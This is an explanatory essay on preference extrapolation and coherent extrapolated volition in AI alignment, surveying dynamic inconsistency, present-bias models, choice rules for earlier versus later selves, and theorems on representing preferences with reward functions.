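# Dynamic inconsistency in extrapolated preferences, and whether one idealised value set can be recovered

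## What preference extrapolation is and what the objection says

Preference extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would value after specified changes, such as more information, more time to think or more self-control. Moral philosophers have long used the idea, notably in ideal-adviser theories, which equate a person's good with what a better-informed version of that person would recommend. The best-known version in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people value, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, usually called CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want after such changes, wherever those wishes agree. Critics doubt that the procedure would lead to one set of values, and that people living now would have good reason to accept whatever values it did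 lead to.

### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who faces two boxes and knows that exactly one holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request but leave him without the diamond.

Yudkowsky lists four ways to say what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will look back and wish he had chosen B, which would have left him satisfied. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B himself. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and contrasts it with Fred's decision to choose box A. Here all four descriptions support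 giving him box B, but in other cases they can conflict. For example, a drug that made Fred content with an empty box would take away the disappointment and the regret, but he still would not have his diamond.

An AI designer has larger reasons to worry about literal instructions. Yudkowsky imagines an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thinks a short list of good principles would not help much. He pictures human motivation as a function that adds together hundreds of parts, though he grants that real minds do not run on such functions. If programmers copied only ten of the parts, even accurately, the AI would disregard the others, and it might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. A list would also preserve its writers' mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement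 on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

So the AI should work out what people want from the people themselves, and correct for their errors as the helper corrects for Fred's. The diamond example is an easy case because Fred's information changes but his aim doesn't. For a harder case, Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him what the code of a well-designed AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. An education that long changes what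 a person wants as well as what he knows about how to get it, and the dispute over extrapolation is almost entirely about such cases.

### The formula

Yudkowsky defines CEV in a sentence of eight clauses, which he calls poetic and then explains one at a time. The AI is to act on what our wish would be if we

- "knew more": the AI corrects the false beliefs behind a choice, as with Fred and box B;
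- "thought faster": it allows for more or better thinking. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear;
- "were more the people we wished we were": it gives less weight to traits that people would remove from themselves if they could, and more to the ones they aspire to;
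- "had grown up farther together": it models people as developing in one another's company, because Yudkowsky thinks that social contact is part of what makes them kinder.

Two clauses restrict what the AI may do with the result. The first is that it acts only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". If humanity's future wishes depend on decisions nobody has made yet, the AI leaves the options open and waits. The second is that it acts only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Strength and clarity count here as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

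The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI counts only the desires and traits that a person would want it to count. Before it works out what Fred's extrapolated self wants, it has to check whether Fred wants a given desire included in the extrapolation. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" covers the possibility that people would want a different procedure, in which case CEV rewrites or replaces itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out which procedure people want.

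The clauses about knowledge and thought discount behaviour that results from ignorance or haste. The clause about how to extrapolate relies on present wishes, since it gives today's person a say over which parts of him count. "More the people we wished we were" combines the two by overruling what a person does in favour of what he wishes he were like. The clause about growing up together adds a social history that nobody has lived through and that neither conduct nor present wishes fully determine. None of these clauses discards behaviour completely. Yudkowsky writes that even a momentary whim "does count for something", though a later self's predictable horror may outweigh it.

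Yudkowsky's second story about Fred shows how the overruling would work. Fred decides to murder Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines an observer who can look inside Fred's mind and finds that Fred simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody, a hope that should strengthen over the years. When the observer models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred gives up the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

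The story contains three kinds of evidence about what Fred values. His decision to kill is present behaviour, meaning what a person chooses now, including choices made from habit, temptation or by mistake. His principle about hatred is a stated value when he voices it. His hope of becoming someone who hates nobody is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences or how they should change. Economists and psychologists make related distinctions. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) contrasts revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, with ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Li also describes the "attitude-behavior gap", the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do.

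Yudkowsky keeps one of Fred's statements and rejects another, the claim that Steve needs stopping, after looking at the feelings behind them and at how Fred would change. So he is not simply ranking Fred's words above his deeds.

### The objection

The objection to preference extrapolation has no standard statement. Critics have raised parts of it separately in forum comments, essays and philosophy papers, and together these amount to two complaints.

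One form of the objection concerns the steps of extrapolation, in which a person learns facts, hears arguments, or has traits strengthened or weakened. Somebody has to choose these steps and their order. If a different choice or order would have led the same person to different values, then the programmers or chance, rather than anything about her, determine which result counts as "what she would want".

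The other complaint is about what authority a designer has for treating part of Fred's conduct as error. CEV takes much of its standard for error from Fred's own present wishes about himself, but those wishes come from the same mind at the same time as the conduct. Fred might voice them out of vanity or convention, or because he has never had to live by them. If such influences are a reason to discount his conduct, they seem to be a reason to discount many of his stated wishes too.

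Reversing the murder story shows the difficulty. If the observer models a Fred with weaker scruples but the same hatred, that Fred would presumably repudiate the scruples. Asking what Fred would say after a change tends to favour whichever trait the modeller has left in place, so something else has to determine which trait to weaken. In Yudkowsky's version, Fred's present wish to hate nobody largely determines this.

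Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He says that extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self", because there is nowhere else to start. A person cannot become wiser in order to choose a definition of wisdom, because becoming wiser already requires one. She can choose a definition after learning more and thinking faster, and the wiser self who results can then choose a better one. This avoids the circularity, but it also means that the present self's first choice influences everything after it, which was the complaint about authority. A similar concession appears on Arbital, which lists greater self-control among the directions of extrapolation and notes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others.

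Yudkowsky concedes more about routes. He allows that different acceptable definitions of volition may settle into different "self-consistent attractors", stable results that are each best by their own criterion. He accepts this as long as the outcome is a good place to live, and he says that the programmers' choices will make huge differences. He therefore never promised a single endpoint, and a proof that there are several would not refute his essay. Such a proof would be a stronger objection to any scheme that needs one idealised value set as an AI's goal. The strength of the complaint about routes against CEV itself depends on how far apart the endpoints lie and whether some of them are terrible.

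### Three failures that are easy to confuse

People arguing about extrapolation often conflate dynamic inconsistency, path dependence and endpoints that the starting person would reject. Any one of these can occur without the others.

A person is dynamically inconsistent (or time-inconsistent) when she ranks the same options differently at different times although she has learned nothing relevant in between. Fred's switch to box B after looking inside does not count, because he learned something. A woman is dynamically inconsistent if on Sunday night she prefers getting up at six to sleeping late, at six on Monday she prefers sleeping late, and by noon she has returned to her Sunday preference. Now suppose that whenever she thinks the question through, in whatever order, she concludes that she should get up, and that even at six she would accept this if someone took her through the reasoning.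 Her rankings reverse, but her reflection has one endpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* distinguishes people like her, who have continuing concerns but serve them badly, from people so fragmented over time that they have no continuing concerns. Extrapolation looks much more promising for her than for someone in the second group.

Reflection is path-dependent if the lasting values a person reaches depend on which steps she takes or on their order. For example, she might end up with different values depending on which of two opposed books on ethics she reads, or which she reads first. If rereading both books would lead her to the same values either way, the two routes share an endpoint, which is a set of values that further reflection of the specified kind no longer changes. Path dependence can occur without dynamic inconsistency. Suppose an open-minded student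 is won over for good by whichever book she reads first, and would have been happy at the outset with either result. She is not dynamically inconsistent, because she changes her mind only when she meets new arguments.

An example of a rejected endpoint is an American in 1800 who recoils from interracial marriage, though every route through the facts and arguments would lead him to accept it. His rankings stay steady until he learns something, but he does not want them to change in this way.

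It is debatable whether that last case is a failure. Yudkowsky compares the America of 1800 with that of 2000 and remarks that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. He takes it as guaranteed that something in a good future would horrify people alive today, and he asks whether the past should have a veto. If a person is horrified by their extrapolated values, that is therefore weak evidence that the extrapolation has gone wrong, since moral progress and a corrupted process could both cause that reaction. It also matters whether the person objects before or after hearing the reasons, and Yudkowsky uses "distance" as a measure of how hard the result would be to explain to them.

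Yet Yudkowsky gives ordinary people a much stricter rule. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because humans extrapolate one another unreliably and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which is plausible as far as reliability goes. But predicting the friend better would not by itself give the AI the friend's consent, and someone who thinks the rule protects consent will want it to apply to the AI too.

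Each failure obstructs the procedure at a different point. With dynamic inconsistency, the designer does not know whether to start from Sunday night's wishes or Monday morning's. With path dependence, the designer has to choose among several results. When the starting person rejects the endpoint, the designer has one clear answer, but the person it is for does not agree to it. This strengthens the complaint about authority, because the person's present wishes were supposed to justify the procedure and its result goes against them. A perfect simulation of the person's brain would remove none of these difficulties.

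### Where the proposal stands

In 2004 Yudkowsky meant CEV as the goal for the first superintelligence, which he hoped would be running before anyone else built a self-improving AI without such a goal. Later advice on Arbital, in a text to which Yudkowsky added a note in 2023, is more cautious. It says CEV suits an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it to a complicated target. It suggests that their first AI should probably be a more limited system that carries out particular tasks, and that they might agree on CEV for their second.

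Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is still in use as an account of what an aligned AI would ultimately be for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion takes place, was still being edited in April 2026. It presents the idea as a case for AI that does "what we want it to do and not what we tell it to". Towards Keeperhood (2026), in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn* gives CEV its own section in an introduction to the field. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, calls CEV the long-standing proposal for saying what "human values" means, and offers a replacement.

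Some of the argument has moved from humanity's extrapolated wishes to those of one powerful individual. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues for the hopeful view, and *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* argues against it. A commenter on the second essay thinks the question matters because successful alignment would probably produce an AI that follows the instructions of somebody fairly power-hungry. The same commenter guesses that about 1% of people are more sadistic than empathetic, and doubts that most people would choose to permanently lock in their current values.

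## Preferences that reverse over time, and rules for choosing between a person's earlier and later selves

The simplest difficulty for an extrapolation procedure is dynamic inconsistency. Suppose a woman wants on Sunday to exercise the next day, but on Monday she stays on the sofa. Economists have studied such cases since the 1950s, and they and some philosophers have proposed rules for deciding which preference should count.

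### Strotz's problem and present bias

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a fixed period and picks the plan that looks best today. Strotz concluded that, if the consumer were free to reconsider the plan, in general he would not keep to it, even if everything he expected about his future desires and means turned out to be right.

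A consumer may abandon his earlier plan because of how he discounts the future. Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a later pleasure more or less weight. One is the date itself. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and this reason is as strong in March as in August. The other is how far away the date is, so the champagne may matter more to him as the day gets closer. When the consumer first plans, he spreads his consumption so that a little more of it would be worth the same to him, after discounting, at every date. When he plans again later, the remaining dates are closer and their weights have changed, so the old plan usually no longer meets this condition.

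Strotz proved that discounting by distance from the present avoids preference reversals only if the weight on a payoff falls by a constant proportion for each unit of delay, so that a payoff t periods away has weight k^t for some constant k. The relative weight of any two future dates then stays the same as both approach. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division when 1957 arrives. Strotz called this the harmony case and thought that anyone who considered it realistic should explain why people would discount that way. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is at odds with himself over time, provided that he takes the conflict into account.

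The usual modern model of the conflict is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called present bias. In the form given by Laibson (2018), a person at time t values a stream of payoffs u at

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + ...].

Here δ is an ordinary constant discount factor, which Strotz found does not make preferences reverse. The factor β is below 1 and multiplies all future payoffs equally, so the weight given to a cost or benefit jumps on the day it becomes present.

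Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so there is no other discounting. Exercising tomorrow takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 units of benefit the day after. Today, both are in the future, so both are halved and the plan is worth 0.5(−6 + 8) = +1. Tomorrow, the effort is immediate and only the benefit is halved, so exercising is worth −6 + 4 = −2. The person plans to exercise and then declines. With these payoffs, she reverses whenever β is below 0.75. If δ were the only discount factor, the plan would be worth δ(−6 + 8δ) today and −6 + 8δ tomorrow. These values always have the same sign, so she would never reverse.

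Reversals can also be a matter of degree. In an example of Laibson's, effort e has an immediate disutility of ½e² and a delayed benefit of e. Someone planning ahead discounts both by β and plans e = 1. When the time comes, she discounts only the benefit and chooses e = β, which is half the planned effort if β is 0.5. A designer who saw her do that much work might not guess that she had planned to do twice as much.

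Preferring things sooner is not enough to show dynamic inconsistency. Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused" for the wider class of such preferences and treat present bias as a special case. For instance, someone who finds it unpleasant to resist cake might take it every time, expect in advance to do so, and not want to be stopped. Reversals are therefore harder to identify from behaviour alone, and a designer who corrects every indulgence will sometimes correct a settled preference.

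### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

People can respond to their own preference reversals in different ways. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) illustrates such a reversal with a worker who can watch no television, one episode or two during a coffee break. Before the break, she ranks one episode first and two last because watching two would leave her work unfinished. After the first episode, she ranks two first, one second and none last. When the break is over, she returns to her original ranking.

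A naive worker plans to watch one episode but watches two, which is the worst outcome by the ranking she holds before and afterwards. A sophisticated worker predicts that she would go on to the second episode, so she treats the choice as one between none and two, and watches none. This avoids the worst outcome, but at every moment she would have preferred one episode to none. A resolute worker decides on one episode, watches it and stops, although by then she would prefer to go on.

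Strotz's consumer is a "spendthrift" if he is naive. If he foresees the problem, he can bind his later self, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast, or he can choose the best plan among those he will actually carry out. A sophisticated exerciser could give a friend some money on Sunday, which she forfeits if she stays at home on Monday. If she would feel the forfeit on Monday as a loss of more than 2, she will exercise. Since her Sunday self values the plan at +1, she should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit of value that day to make this commitment.

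Sophistication sometimes leads to choices that are worse however events turn out. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, shows this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The chooser dislikes bets with unknown odds. She can accept a small bonus and a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of winning is one third, whatever the mixture. Alternatively, she can see the coin land first and then bet on black after heads or yellow after tails, with twice the bonus. Before the coin is tossed, she prefers this second arrangement because the odds are the same and the bonus is larger. But once the coin has landed heads, the bet on black has unknown odds, and she would switch to a bet on red. She foresees this and settles for the first arrangement,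 which in every possible case pays less than her preferred plan would have paid.

The coin flip gives her no information about the urn, and her plan already covered both outcomes. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, notes that new information may change what a time-consistent planner does next, but not her ranking of plans that already specify what to do in each event. The urn chooser therefore counts as dynamically inconsistent, even though she is not impatient. A designer who equates dynamic inconsistency with weakness of will would misread her.

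A resolute chooser would avoid the loss by sticking to her plan. Jaffray asks why her later self should cooperate, since the sophisticated solution is the one recommended in game theory for players who cannot bind one another. He answers that successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from each other. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating serves her concerns best, even when that means acting against her preference at the time.

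It is hard to say which concerns decide what is best. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* points out that if the worker's preferences set the standard, the standard changes when her preferences change after the first episode. She would then approve of a policy of resisting temptation on every occasion except this one. McClennen also compares resoluteness to cooperation between people, because the worker's successive selves all prefer one episode to none. But if these selves are like separate people, the later self never agreed to the arrangement. If they are one person, she has changed her mind, and people don't usually owe anything to preferences they have given up.

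According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a planner should generally avoid changing a plan in ways she will later regret. This favours stopping after one episode, since she will regret the second by the end of the afternoon. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, so a designer who consults the later self still needs a way to tell when her regret deserves weight.

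### Siding with the long-run view

Economists often judge a present-biased person's choices by setting β to 1. Under this long-run criterion, the exercise session is worth −6 + 8 = +2, so she should go. This matches her preference on Sunday, when both payoffs are in the future and β therefore shrinks them equally. The criterion thus favours her earlier self over the self who faces the immediate effort. CEV's clause about being more the people we wished we were would often favour the earlier self too.

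The criterion assumes that β measures a mistake and that δ measures what she really values. Strotz's theorem doesn't support this assumption. It shows that constant discounting is consistent, but a person with no present bias and a δ of 0.7 would consistently never plan to exercise, since −6 + 5.6 is negative. A designer who thinks this person is also making a mistake is relying on a view about how much the future should matter, and has to defend that view separately.

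If people regarded their own present bias as a fault, they should be willing to pay for protection from it, as the exerciser was. But according to Laibson (2015), experimental subjects rarely agree to pay a significant price to have their options reduced, and markets have produced very little commitment without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students. This is weaker evidence against the long-run view than it looks. Laibson modelled procrastinators who are present-biased by construction and found that in many leading cases their demand for commitment disappears once the model has realistic values for such things as the cost of delay and the direct cost of commitment. People may fail to buy commitment because they underestimate their own bias or because it costs too much. Their refusal therefore doesn't show that they side with Monday, but the designer still lacks the endorsement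 he was looking for.

In other cases, the later preference seems the better guide. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* discusses an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her change of preference has the usual signs of temptation, because it happened under pressure and may reverse. But she now knows how the pain feels, and her request plausibly reflects what she cares about more accurately than her earlier decision did. Under the long-run criterion, she gives the pain too much weight because it is present, but her earlier self may have given it too little. The criterion also gives no guidance in the urn example, because there is no β to adjust.

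### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule that favours neither the earlier nor the later self. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is also available, no matter when or in what circumstances she chooses. If she chooses exercise in advance and rejects it on the day, the rule ranks neither option above the other.

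The rule can rank the session against staying at home only at some costs. With the benefit still at 8 and β at 0.5, she chooses the session both in advance and on the day if it costs less than 4, so it is better than staying at home. If it costs more than 8, she rejects it both times, so staying at home is better. Between 4 and 8 her choices conflict, as they do for the original session, which costs 6. In the television example, one episode is better than none, because she prefers it before, during and after the break. This counts against the sophisticated worker's choice to watch nothing. But the rule can't rank one episode against two, which was the choice that made the case difficult.

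The rule assumes that a person's choices are a good guide to their interests whenever those choices all agree. If a heavy smoker has never refused a cigarette, the rule ranks smoking above abstaining for him, however much he wishes he could stop. The rule also becomes less informative as evidence accumulates, because further observations can only add conflicts. A single strange choice can cancel a ranking that years of consistent choices had supported.

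Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. This is reasonable for someone who picks the wrong bottle because she misread the label. Present bias is harder, since the exerciser understands on Monday exactly what the session's drawbacks and benefits will be. Discarding her Monday choice would require a theory of error that goes beyond misunderstanding, and the rule would no longer be neutral. A partial ranking would not amount to a single idealised value set, but it could still be useful as a limit on what an AI may do, because the AI could make some changes without overriding any of her standpoints.

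### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Much writing on self-control assumes a picture of the person like the influential one Cowen describes in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, in which each individual has a rational long-run self and an impulsive short-run self. The long-run self destroys the cigarettes and leaves the credit cards at home so that the short-run self cannot use them. Given this picture, the long-run criterion looks natural because it gives the rational self what it wants.

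Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that nobody has observed such a self. They argue that economists who "purify" preferences treat a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes every error. Psychologists have found many processes that produce inconsistent choices, but none that would produce consistent ones if the others stopped interfering. A diner who picks whichever dessert is at the front of the counter might do the same with better information and unlimited attention, because a dessert really does appeal to her more when she sees it first. She has made no mistake of reasoning, and there may be no fact about which dessert she would choose if position had no influence. Sugden instead proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without reconstructing their preferences.

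This criticism is a serious problem for the long-run criterion, which needs a δ-discounting self whose preferences exist underneath the present-biased ones. It applies less to the basic form of Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which uses only choices that people make, but it applies more once an analyst discards some of those choices. It also applies to preference extrapolation. When Yudkowsky's observer models Fred with less hatred and finds that he no longer wants to kill Steve, the observer assumes that the remaining view is Fred's own.

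A defender of purification can reply that it needs much less than an inner agent. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* is not about welfare economics, but it offers a basis for this reply. It suggests that a preference between two outcomes may be a summary of a person's underlying desires and concerns, and that the summary can be wrong. The worker who wants a second episode still wants to finish her work, but for a few minutes her preference fails to reflect how much she wants to. Her preference soon reverts, which is some evidence of this. On this view, the desire and the mistaken summary both belong to the same ordinary person, and neither requires a hidden self with complete and consistent preferences.

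The reply works where there is independent evidence of a continuing concern that the momentary choice serves badly. It does little for the diner, who may have no lasting concern that favours either dessert. Even for the worker, it may not single out one ranking. The same work considers the possibility that a person's underlying desires permit several rankings equally well. She can then have a reason to stick to one of them, because moving between them could leave her with an outcome that all of them rank as worse, but this reason doesn't determine which one to stick to. So the defence can justify correcting particular choices, but a designer who needs a full ranking of outcomes would have to supply much of it himself.

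### Weighing past, present and future selves

The television worker goes back to her old ranking within the hour. But people's values can also change for good, and then a correction may have no stable concern to restore. Pettigrew (2018) begins *Choosing for Changing Selves* with his own long hesitation over whether to adopt a child. He thought parenthood might change how much he valued time with friends, in which case his values when deciding would differ from his values when living with the decision.

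Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities (strengths of preference) of their past, present and future selves. In one of his examples, Fernando's pension scheme offers him a binding option to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando favours accepting now, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

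Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that present Fernando values the charity option at 10 and the children option at 4, and that retired Fernando will value them at 3 and 8. With equal weights, charity averages 6.5 and the children 6, so he should sign, as he should whenever present Fernando has more than about 45% of the weight. Averaging gives an answer even though the two selves disagree, unlike Bernheim and Rangel's rule, and it treats neither self as mistaken, unlike the long-run criterion.

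The answer depends on how the designer compares one self's utilities with another's. Doubling all of a person's utility numbers leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. But if retired Fernando's values are doubled to 6 and 16, the equally weighted averages become 8 for charity and 10 for the children, and Fernando should refuse. Pettigrew gives a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible and considers several ways to fix a common scale. Averaging across one person's selves raises the same problem as adding up the welfare of different people.

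A rule meant to reconcile changing preferences can also produce a new reversal if its weights change over time. Suppose that Fernando always gives 60% of the weight to whichever self is choosing and 40% to the other. On the original numbers, he now scores charity at 7.2 and the children at 5.6. When he retires, his retired self gets the 60%, and the scores become 5.8 for charity and 6.4 for the children. He would then undo his decision if he could. Pettigrew accepts some instability of this kind, and argues that a person whose changing preferences leave him open to exploitation need not be irrational. This is a fair defence of Fernando, but it does not help an engineer who wants to give an AI a fixed goal.

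In some of Pettigrew's cases, the choice determines which future self will exist to be consulted. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Deborah can conceive now, while she has a virus that would give the child a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, or wait three months and avoid the risk. If she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child too much to exchange it for the healthier one she might have had. Few people would consider this a reason to conceive now. Any method that relies on later approval, including extrapolation, faces the same problem, because a process that changes someone's values can also cause her to approve of the result.

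Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he has a meta-preference to value seriousness slightly less. He probably will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Unlike Deborah, Giang already wants to change, so a designer who helps him change has his agreement at the start as well as at the end.

### What one reward function requires

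A designer who has chosen a standpoint, or a set of weights, still has to express the result as a goal that a machine can pursue. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical feedback, the goal is usually a reward function. It assigns a number to each step of experience, and the system tries to make the expected total as large as possible. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward function can represent. They start with the four axioms of expected utility theory, stated for sequences of experience and for gambles between such sequences:

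- completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C;
- independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate;
- continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

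Preferences satisfy all four exactly when some utility function represents them, so that better gambles have higher expected utility. That function may depend on a whole history, however, and a reward has to be computable from the latest step. For this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same first step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step:

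u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Together the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a step-by-step reward with discount factor γ.

Present bias violates the fifth axiom. Let A be exercising today and benefiting tomorrow, which is worth −2 to the exerciser, and let B be staying at home, which is worth 0. If an uneventful day comes before each, A is worth +1 and B is still worth 0. For the difference to change from −2 to +1, γ would have to be −0.5, which the axiom rules out. No reward function on these steps can therefore represent her preferences as they stand. A designer could build a utility function from Sunday's ranking of whole histories, but the theorem does not justify preferring Sunday's ranking to Monday's.

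The other axioms can fail in people whose preferences never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course, and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a seventh day would make her prefer the holiday. It doesn't, so completeness fails. Transitivity fails in Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, a man wearing a device that can deliver electric current at 1,001 settings. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up one setting and can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each setting to the one below it. But he also prefers the lowest setting to the agony of the highest, so his preferences form a cycle.

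Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people are known to violate the axioms of rational choice. They answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes people's goals can be rationally expressed. This is enough to defend the mathematics, but the assumption is itself disputed in the debate over extrapolation, because a critic doubts that a rationally expressible goal lies behind Monday's behaviour or Kay's hesitation. The theorem specifies the form an idealised value set must have for a reward function to represent it, but does not establish whether a given person has such a value set.

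### Merging aims with different discount rates

A person can be inconsistent over time even if each of her aims is consistent on its own. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 per step, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted play and work. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. But the calculation is the same tomorrow, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, the plan it ranked lowest of the three.

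Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose that each aim satisfies the expected utility axioms and is dynamically consistent. No method of combining aims works for every possible set of them if the combined preferences must also have these two properties, be indifferent between two options whenever every aim is, and give every aim some influence. The economist John Harsanyi showed that the expected utility axioms and the indifference condition together force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the aims' values, with fixed weights. Dynamic consistency requires the combined value to have a single discount factor. But moving one step into the future multiplies the first aim's contribution by 0.9 and the second's by 0.5, and no single factor can equal both.

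An agent that discounts two aims by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per period can reverse its preference about a choice two periods ahead. If it weights the aims equally today, one unit of the first is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and two units of the second are worth 2 × 0.5² = 0.50, so it plans to choose the first. If it weights the aims equally again when the time comes, it compares 1 with 2 and chooses the second.

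To stay consistent, the agent must carry its old weights forward. At each step it multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's own discount factor, so after two periods the weights are 0.81 and 0.25 and the comparison is again 0.81 against 0.50. The same rule ends the procrastination. After one step of play, the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working from now on is then worth 2.70 and playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. The drawback is that its reward now depends on history as well as on the current situation, which is what "non-Markovian" means in Pitis's title.

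The present-biased exerciser is a limiting case of the same problem. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, her preferences are an equal mixture of two aims, one that counts every day alike and one that counts only the current day. On Sunday, exercise is worth 2 under the first aim and 0 under the second, which averages to +1. On Monday the values are 2 and −6, which average to −2. If she carries Sunday's weights forward, the second aim counts only Sunday and has no effect on later choices, so Monday's decision follows the long-run criterion. If she begins on Monday instead, she skips that day's session and is patient from Tuesday on. Consistency therefore supports the long-run view only from the second day, and gives special treatment to whichever day the procedure starts on.

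Pitis notes that dynamic consistency, together with some mild conditions, amounts to a "first period dictatorship", in which the preferences of the first moment decide everything afterwards. In the example with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the first aim outweighs the second by more than 350 to 1 after ten periods, however important the person would then consider each aim. Pitis sees this as a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long horizons, since people's preferences change and later generations should not be stuck with those of their ancestors. The same concern applies to an AI that extrapolates one person's values once and then keeps to the result.

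Pitis's compromise is "historical discounting". At each step, the agent blends the weights it has carried forward with those of its current aims, giving the old weights a share η. He tests this on a procrastinator whose tastes change over the first ten steps, from wanting to play immediately to wanting to play one day in every ten. The last column gives the value of the resulting course of action, judged by the procrastinator's initial preferences.

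| Share η given to old weights | Best course | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play for 5 steps, then every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | play for 3 steps, then every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9 the first self loses about 3% of the value it could have had, and later selves eventually get the occasional play they have come to want. This is a good compromise if one has already decided that both should have a say. But the first self does best when η is 1, and a later self who wants its day of play would prefer a lower value. Pitis doesn't argue for a particular value, so whoever builds the system has to decide how quickly the earlier person's wishes should give way to the later person's.

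## Whether stated values can overrule present behaviour

The rules for handling preference reversals choose between a person's standpoints at different times. Fred, however, decides to kill Steve while believing that hatred never justifies killing. No discount factor explains this conflict, and waiting might not resolve it. An AI that stops Fred by appealing to his own values needs a reason to side with one part of him against another, and the complaint about authority is that the AI has no good reason.

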